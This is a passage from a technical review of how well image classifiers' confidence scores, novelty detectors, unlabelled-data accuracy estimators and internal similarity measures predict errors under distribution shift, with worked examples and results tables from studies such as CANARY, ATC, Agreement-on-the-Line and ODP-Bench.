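To choose which predictions to check, people need a score that ranks wrong answers below right ones. Here the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured an AUC of 0.876 for a ResNet-50's confidence on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It fell to 0.810 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and rooms, and to 0.554 on ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because an earlier ResNet-50 failed on them. Low confidence is therefore often a useful warning of an error, but on ImageNet-A it is little better than chance.

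Shin and Kim trace part of the problem to how much information confidence discards. With class scores z = Wh + b, as before, a small change δ in the penultimate representation h changes the confidence s by approximately

$$\Delta s\approx \nabla_h s\cdot\delta,\qquad \nabla_h s=W^{\top}\nabla_z s$$

To first order, the confidence score s does not change when the penultimate features h move in a direction perpendicular to the gradient ∇ₕs. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features, so there are 2,047 independent directions of this kind.

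For example, suppose a network has two features, h₁ and h₂, and two classes, with scores of h₁ for the first class and 0 for the second. An image with h₁ = 3 gets a confidence of 95%. Now suppose h₂ always lies between −1 and 1 on training images, but a new camera pushes it to 20 and leaves h₁ at 3. The representation has changed drastically, but the confidence is still 95% because neither score depends on h₂.

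This argument is limited because the gradient's direction varies from image to image, and large changes need not follow the first-order approximation. It also applies to any other single score, including a distance from the training data, since each has just one gradient direction at each point. Counting the directions that confidence ignores therefore doesn't show that it is a poor warning. That depends on whether those directions contain information about errors, which Shin and Kim tested by experiment.

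### Adding a measure of unusual features

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, combines confidence with a second score and requires no retraining. It starts from the penultimate features of correctly classified training images and removes the 512 directions in which these vary most. Shin and Kim found that distances involving those directions mostly reflect how well the classes are separated, which confidence already reflects. What remains of each image's features is its residual.

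For a new image, CANARY measures how far its residual is from the residuals of training images in the predicted class, using the distance to the 100th nearest one. It then compares both scores with those of correctly classified validation images. Let s_m be the share of those images with no higher confidence than the new one, and s_r the share with a larger residual distance. The combined score is

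$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$$

Suppose one image has s_m = 0.6 but a very unusual residual, with s_r = 0.02, while another has s_m = 0.3 and s_r = 0.5. With w = 0.7, their scores are −1.53 and −1.05, so the first image ranks as less trustworthy despite its higher confidence. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.68 and −1.18, so the first image ranks as more trustworthy. Shin and Kim choose w for each network on ordinary validation images, and their values ranged from 0.70 to 0.95.

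They tested five networks, each under 77 conditions: 75 combinations of corruption and severity, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the set of drawings and sculptures. Their main measure follows the error rate among accepted images as the network rejects more of those with low scores. By this measure, CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of the 385 conditions. By AUC it did so in 379, and its largest loss was 0.0002. The table gives the AUC of confidence followed by that of CANARY, and includes ObjectNet, which they tested separately:

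| Network | Average of 77 conditions | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.839 → 0.840 | 0.554 → 0.556 | 0.824 → 0.831 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 0.853 → 0.858 | 0.698 → 0.712 | 0.837 → 0.852 | 0.818 → 0.826 |
| EfficientNet-B4 (convolutional) | 0.832 → 0.841 | 0.624 → 0.640 | 0.813 → 0.841 | 0.802 → 0.820 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.854 → 0.855 | 0.684 → 0.687 | 0.827 → 0.829 | 0.822 → 0.822 |
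| Swin-B (transformer) | 0.830 → 0.838 | 0.669 → 0.680 | 0.820 → 0.839 | 0.794 → 0.809 |

The gains were mostly larger on the three natural shifts than on corruptions, but the largest gain, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, was only 0.028. CANARY's AUC for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A was still close to chance. Losses were rare partly because, with a weight of 0.95, the combined score stays close to confidence.

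Among the convolutional networks, the gains were clear for ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4 but very small for ResNet-50, where a simpler score that ignores the predicted class did equally well. Of the two transformers, Swin-B showed a clear gain and ViT-B/16 almost none. Shin and Kim attribute these differences to the AUC of confidence on ordinary images, with CANARY adding more where that AUC is lower. To check this, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning, and the version with the less informative confidence gained more. They made no such comparison for a convolutional network.

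On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, CANARY raised the AUC of two convolutional networks by only 0.004 and 0.001. Shin and Kim suggest that the residual carries little information in these networks because they are convolutional. Their ImageNet results don't support this, since the residual distance alone had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77 in the three convolutional networks, compared with 0.55 to 0.57 in the CIFAR-100 ones. The cause is more likely something about the CIFAR-100 networks or their training, perhaps that networks trained on small images compress features more strongly.

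There are some errors that neither score can detect. In the earlier one-feature example, the shift gave cats exactly the value that dogs had in training. The network therefore labels a shifted cat a dog with high confidence, and the cat's features look normal for that class. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect such failures.

### Unusual images and wrong answers

Novelty detectors often rely on distance from the training data alone. For example, deep k-nearest neighbours measures how far an image's penultimate-layer features are from those of the nearest training images of any class. When Shin and Kim used it to separate a ResNet-50's right predictions from its wrong ones on ObjectNet, its AUC was 0.35, worse than chance. In about two thirds of pairs of one correctly classified and one misclassified image, the misclassified image was closer to the training data.

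Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, used the same detector on radar images. They trained 50 ResNet-20s, differing only in their starting weights, to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated images with strong random noise added. They set the detector's threshold so that it would flag about 1% of such noisy images. The table shows the share of images it flagged and the network's accuracy, in per cent, for four networks that the researchers examined closely:

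| Network | Simulated, no noise: flagged | Simulated, no noise: accuracy | Measured: flagged | Measured: accuracy | Measured, steeper angle: flagged | Measured, steeper angle: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.2 | 98.4 | 30.2 | 69.0 | 87.7 | 26.3 |
| B | 92.0 | 91.0 | 30.3 | 79.9 | 88.6 | 67.5 |
| C | 48.3 | 99.1 | 15.8 | 81.1 | 81.6 | 44.7 |
| D | 90.6 | 93.5 | 32.1 | 87.2 | 95.6 | 80.7 |

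The detector flagged 48% to 92% of the noise-free simulated images, although the networks classified at least 91% of them correctly. It flagged far fewer of the measured images, which come from real radar, but the networks were less accurate on those. Removing the noise makes an image unlike the training images without making the target harder to recognise, so a detector that measures only this difference can't distinguish harmless changes from those that cause errors.

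The accuracy on noise-free images may be somewhat inflated. The networks had trained on noisy versions of 806 of the 1,345 images, so only 539 were new to them. The steeper-angle set is small, with 114 images from two classes.

Within the measured set, accuracy was 10 to 24 points lower on images the detector flagged than on unflagged ones, so checking the flagged images first would have found errors faster than checking at random. But the share of flagged images was a poor guide to accuracy across datasets or networks. Network D had the most flagged images at the steeper angle and also the highest accuracy there. Across all 50 networks, fewer flagged images went with higher accuracy only on the ordinary measured set, and the correlation was weak (0.36).

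Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, separated the two tasks more directly. They applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. One part of the study tested whether a detector's score separates right from wrong predictions on ordinary images. The other tested whether it separates ordinary images from images that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. The table gives average AUCs for three detectors:

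| Detector | Right from wrong predictions | Rightly classified images from unseen classes | Wrongly classified images from unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM (feature statistics from many layers) | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM was good at recognising unseen classes but no better than guessing at finding errors on familiar ones. Confidence was much better at finding errors, but it often failed to distinguish misclassified images of familiar classes from images of unseen classes. So doing well on one of these tasks is weak evidence of doing well on the other.

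More accurate networks weren't reliably better at detecting unseen classes either. Averaged over the detectors, detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with the original method, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of the networks below 76.2% had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy, so that training may explain part of the rise. Above 76.2%, detection stayed roughly level, with a correlation of −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the change to training methods such as blending pairs of images, which raise accuracy but compress the features and make the scores of familiar and unseen classes overlap more.

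The best detector also depended on how the network had been trained. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in detection performance, far more than either did alone. Several detectors, including some of the highest-ranked, did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop and compare detectors. So their published results may overstate how well they would work on a network with more modern training.

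## Can the loss be estimated from unlabelled data or internal activations?

Ranking predictions by confidence helps people decide which ones to check, but a hospital considering a network also needs to know how often the network will be right on the hospital's own scans. The hospital could measure this by labelling enough of those scans, but labelling costs money. Unlabelled scans are usually plentiful, so several methods try to estimate accuracy from them alone.

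### Identical images, different accuracies

No method that uses only unlabelled scans can give the right accuracy for every way doctors might grade them. Suppose a network classifies 70 clear scans correctly and another 30 borderline ones as healthy. Its accuracy is 100% if the hospital's doctors also grade the borderline scans as healthy, but 70% if they grade them as diseased. The scans are the same in both cases, as are the network's confidence, its features and anything else computed from the scans, so any accuracy estimate based on them would also be the same.

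Ruling out changes in grading doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of the lesions in a training set are melanomas, and that 90% of melanomas and 30% of benign moles are dark. A network that calls every dark lesion a melanoma is then right 80% of the time. In a new clinic, the share of dark lesions is 36% instead of 60%. Under covariate shift, a dark lesion is still a melanoma 75% of the time and a light one is still benign 87.5% of the time. Under label shift, melanomas have become rarer (10% of lesions) but look the same as before. The network's accuracy is

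$$\text{covariate shift: } 0.36\times0.75+0.64\times0.875=0.83$$
$$\text{label shift: } 0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.7=0.72$$

Both assumptions fit the labelled training data and the unlabelled new images perfectly, yet the accuracies differ by 11 points.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, in general, finding a classifier's accuracy on new data is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for that data. If a method could measure any classifier's accuracy without labels, one could find the correct label for a given kind of image by changing the classifier's answer for it and checking whether accuracy rose. Every practical method therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, stated or not.

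### Counting confident predictions

The same paper proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs a labelled validation set from the original source. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images below it equals the network's error rate on that set. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of new images above the threshold.

Here are invented confidences for ten validation images and ten new ones:

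| Images | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|
| Validation | 99, 97, 95, 93, 90, 86, 80, 72, 61, 55 |
| New | 98, 94, 91, 83, 75, 70, 64, 58, 52, 47 |

If the network got two validation images wrong, the threshold must be higher than the confidence of exactly two validation images, so 65% works. Six of the ten new images have confidences above 65%, which gives an estimated accuracy of 60%. Averaging the new confidences would give an estimate of 73%.

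The two validation errors need not be the two images below the threshold. They could be the ones at 86% and 55%. ATC only needs the share of images below the threshold to equal the share of errors, and it assumes that the two shares remain equal after the shift.

That assumption fails when a network is confidently wrong. In the earlier one-feature example of cats and dogs, confidence would stay high and ATC would estimate almost no loss, although accuracy had dropped to 50%. In the 2022 paper, ATC also did worse when the new data contained unfamiliar subtypes of the known classes, or only some of the classes.

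### Agreement between networks

As described earlier, ordinary and shifted accuracy often follow a line, but fitting it normally requires labels from the shifted data. How often pairs of networks agree follows a similar line, which can be fitted without those labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that the two lines had similar slopes and offsets.

For ImageNet-V2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an offset of −0.274, while the accuracy line had a slope of 0.946 and an offset of −0.309. ResNet-152's ordinary accuracy is 0.78 after the probit transform, so the agreement line predicts 0.972 × 0.78 − 0.274 = 0.48 on ImageNet-V2, or an accuracy of about 69%. The model's measured accuracy there was 67.0%.

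A refined version also uses how often each particular network agrees with the others. Write v for a network's transformed accuracy on ordinary images and u for the unknown one on shifted images. For networks i and j, let A_P and A_Q be their transformed agreement on ordinary and shifted images, and let a be the slope of the agreement line. Each pair then gives one equation:

$$\tfrac12(u_i+u_j)=A_Q^{ij}+a\left[\tfrac12(v_i+v_j)-A_P^{ij}\right]$$

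Three networks give three equations, enough to solve for all three accuracies. With more networks, the method finds the values that fit all the equations best.

The table gives the average error of this version and of ATC, in percentage points, along with the R² of the agreement line:

| Shifted data | R² of agreement line | Error: agreement | Error: ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
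| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

Both methods came within about two points on average where the agreement line fitted well. Their errors were much larger where it fitted badly, though the agreement method's were smaller than the other's. A poor fit is therefore a sign that the estimates may be far off, and it can be checked without labels. A team with only one network can use versions saved during its training, which gave average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

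Even a good fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The match between the two lines is an empirical finding for neural networks on particular datasets, and it did not hold for older methods such as random forests. If the doctors in the first example changed how they grade, the networks would agree with each other exactly as often as before, and the estimate would miss the loss of accuracy. Networks that share a shortcut can also agree on a wrong answer.

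### A comparison of ten methods

Earlier tests of these methods mostly used corrupted images and copies of familiar test sets. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, applying ten of the methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, 27 of images and two of text. For each dataset, it reported the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A value of 1 means the method put the models in exactly the right order.

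ATC and agreement were among the four methods that did best overall. The other two were neighbourhood invariance, which checks whether altered copies of an image keep the same label, and COTT, which compares the network's predictions on the new images with the class frequencies in the validation set. The table gives their rank correlations on some of the image datasets:

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT |
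|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
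| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

Agreement had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, and ATC on 19. On three datasets (CelebA and two sets of wildlife photographs from new cameras), none of the ten methods reached 0.7.

All the methods ranked models badly or inconsistently on the three worst-group sets. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks trained with a shortcut are confidently wrong on these images. To test whether narrow subsets are hard in general, they applied five methods to single classes of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so narrowness alone doesn't explain the failure on the worst-group sets.

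The definition of COTT suggests another reason for its strongly negative results. The Waterbirds test set here contains only water birds on land, while most birds in the labelled data are land birds. A perfect network would classify every test bird as a water bird, so its mix of predicted classes would differ greatly from the mix in the validation labels. A network that relied on the background would classify most of the test birds as land birds, which would bring its mix closer to the validation labels, so COTT would rank the worse network higher.

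A high correlation between estimated and true accuracy can also be less useful than it seems. Ordinary test accuracy already ranks models almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2, so an estimation method adds little to the ranking. A method can rank models correctly while overestimating every accuracy by 20 points. A rank correlation doesn't measure that error, which matters to the hospital in the opening example because it has one network and needs to know how accurate that network is.

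### Detecting a shift does not show harm

Detecting that the data have changed is easier than estimating the lost accuracy. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested several detection methods on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The best one overall compares a classifier's softmax outputs on ordinary and new images, one class at a time.

For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the cumulative distributions of the predicted probability on ordinary and new images and finds the largest gap between them. If 20% of ordinary images but 55% of new ones get a "dog" probability below 0.1, the gap at that point is 0.35. The test converts the largest gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. Testing ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm, so the method reports a shift only if at least one p-value is below 0.5%,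 which keeps the overall false-alarm rate to at most 5%.

The table shows how often the method detected some of the simulated shifts, in per cent, averaged over cases in which 10%, 50% or all of the images were affected:

| Simulated shift | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong noise | 17 | 63 | 87 | 100 |
| Small rotations, movements and zooms | 0 | 30 | 70 | 93 |
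| Images of one class removed | 0 | 7 | 40 | 70 |

With enough images, a test for distribution shift can detect changes too small to matter. One such test detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant slightly differently, but this had no worrying effect on accuracy. The test also detected a shift when a classifier had learned objects photographed from angles of 0° to 175° and then saw the same objects from 180° to 355°, and again accuracy did not suffer. Conversely, a change in grading rules can do serious harm while leaving the images unchanged, so a test on the images would miss it.

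Rabanser and colleagues judge how harmful a shift is by labelling some of the new data. They train a second classifier to tell new images from ordinary ones, label the images it most confidently identifies as new, and measure the original network's accuracy on those. In their experiments, they needed labels for between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 images. But the most unusual images may be harder or easier than the rest, so the result can misstate the overall loss. A random sample of the same size would be less precise about the unusual images but would give an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy.

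Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm that uses no labels and responds to rising error rather than to shift. It flags images on which the network's confidence is below a threshold. Suppose that it flags 20% of ordinary images, and that 12% of all ordinary images are flagged but classified correctly. If it later flags 45%, the method subtracts the same 12% and infers an error rate of at least 33%. The actual alarm also allows for sampling error and for a loss that users will tolerate.

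This inference assumes that any increase in flagged but correct images is no larger than the share of errors that the flags miss. Fog that lowers a network's confidence without causing errors would break the assumption and could cause a false alarm. If the assumption holds, Schirmer and colleagues can prove a limit on the rate of false alarms, even for a network that keeps adapting to the new data, but confident errors can still go unnoticed.

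### Measures of internal change

The methods so far mainly use a network's outputs. Its internal activations might give an earlier or more specific warning, for instance if the network starts to use the same connections for images of different classes.

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with the contribution of each connection, its weight w times the activation a that it receives. They count the connection from input j to output i as significant if

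$$|w_{ij}a_j|>n\sum_k w_{ik}a_k$$

where n is the number of inputs to the layer. For each class, they record the share of images for which each connection is significant. They then compare these shares between classes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for shares p and q is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Shares of 90% and 50% give 0.37, while 60% and 50% give only 0.02. The average separation between classes was much lower on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R than on ordinary ImageNet pictures:

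| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 (convolutional) | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 0.121 | 0.034 |

An InceptionV3 trained on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, had a separation of 0.012 on ImageNet. Separation therefore distinguishes this kind of memorisation from ordinary learning. In a smaller network, it fell from 0.282 on CIFAR-10 to 0.193 on CIFAR-10.1.

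The analysis covers only fully connected layers, which in InceptionV3 and ResNet-50 means the final classifier. The drop therefore doesn't show where in the convolutional layers the classes began to overlap. Khaitan and Banerjee also group the new images by their true class, which requires labels that could be used to measure accuracy directly.

The rule for significance is also a problem, at least as printed. If three contributions are 3, −1 and 2, their sum is 4 and the threshold is 12, so none counts as significant. If they are −3, 1 and −2, the threshold is −12 and all of them count. In a final layer with hundreds or thousands of inputs, the measure would mostly record which class scores are negative. The results for an untrained transformer fit this reading, since exactly half of its connections were significant for every image. If the experiments used this rule, the drop in separation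 reflects the network's scores more than separate paths through it.

A measure called decision pattern shift does apply to convolutional features. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, compute how much each channel contributes to the score of an image's true class. They multiply the channel's average activation by the sensitivity of the score to that channel. The resulting list of contributions is p(x), and its average over the training images of class c, after scaling each list to the same length, is p̄. The shift is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

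$$\text{DPS}(x)=1-\frac{p(x)\cdot\bar p}{\|p(x)\|\,\|\bar p\|}$$

If the average contributions for a class are in the proportions 4, 3 and 0, an image with contributions of 0, 3 and 4 has a shift of 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. An image with contributions of 8, 6 and 0 has a shift of zero, because only the proportions matter.

On ordinary test images from three datasets, an image's shift correlated strongly (at least 0.78 for the VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet networks tested) with how far its loss exceeded the average training loss of its class. Deng and colleagues also trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and tested it under the strongest corruptions. Snow lowered accuracy by about 25%, blur by about 50% and reduced contrast by about 70%, and the shifts grew in the same order. With coloured digits whose colours no longer matched their labels, the shifts formed several separate clusters, which they attribute to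 the different colours.

Much of the correlation with loss is built in, because in these networks the contributions approximately add up to the score of the true class, which the loss also depends on. An image with a low score for its true class will therefore tend to have both an unusual pattern and a high loss. The calculation also requires the true label. Using the predicted class instead would avoid that, but a cat whose features had moved to where dogs' features normally are would then have a normal dog pattern. Errors in the training labels also weaken the measure. When 20% of them were wrong, the correlation for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.930 to 0.855.

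### Do similarity measures detect changes that matter?

CKA, the layer-similarity measure defined earlier, needs no labels, and researchers often use it to compare representations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether it responds to changes that affect what a network can do.

They first removed directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those in which its outputs varied least. They counted the change as detectable once CKA showed a larger difference than it did between two copies of BERT trained with different random seeds. CKA reached this threshold only after they had removed 97% of the directions. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

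CKA misses such losses because the directions with the most variation dominate it. Suppose a layer has one direction of strength 10 and twenty of strength 1. If all twenty weak directions disappear, the similarity between the old and new representations is

$$\frac{10^4}{\sqrt{(10^4+20)\times10^4}}=0.999$$

Those twenty directions could still have held the features that separate two classes.

Ding and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-14s on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. For each of 19 corruptions, they took the network with the highest accuracy on the corrupted images and tested whether networks less similar to it were also less accurate. They measured similarity by comparing the networks' internal representations of uncorrupted test images. The average rank correlation was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to match another as closely as possible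 and measures the remaining difference. Neither measure was useful for finding the networks that handled corruption badly.

Similarity measures did better when the models differed more in accuracy. Among 100 BERT models whose accuracy on a difficult language test ranged from 0% to nearly 60%, the correlation was 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes distance. Newer measures may improve on these. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.41 and 0.20 on two harder language tests, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for CKA, but neither test involved images.

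The most promising recent result comes from comparing circuits, the small sets of neurons and connections that a network uses to recognise each class. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) scores a network by how similar each class's circuit stays across image sources, minus the average similarity between circuits of different classes. Across 48 models on PACS, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a source left out of training, compared with 0.58 for CKA.

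CKA's 0.58 is far above the 0.04 that Ding and colleagues found, probably because the 48 models were much more varied. They ranged from simple fully connected networks to transformers, while the ResNet-14s differed only in their seeds. It is therefore unclear how well the circuit score would separate similar networks. The paper proves that its rankings become reliable as the number of sources grows, but PACS has only four. The proof also assumes that more accurate models always have higher average scores, which the paper supports with experiments but does not prove.

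The score needs no data from the place where people will use the network, which Banerjee and colleagues present as an advantage. But this also means that a network's score would be the same for every hospital. The score could help a hospital choose between two networks, but it can't show how much accuracy a network will lose at that hospital.
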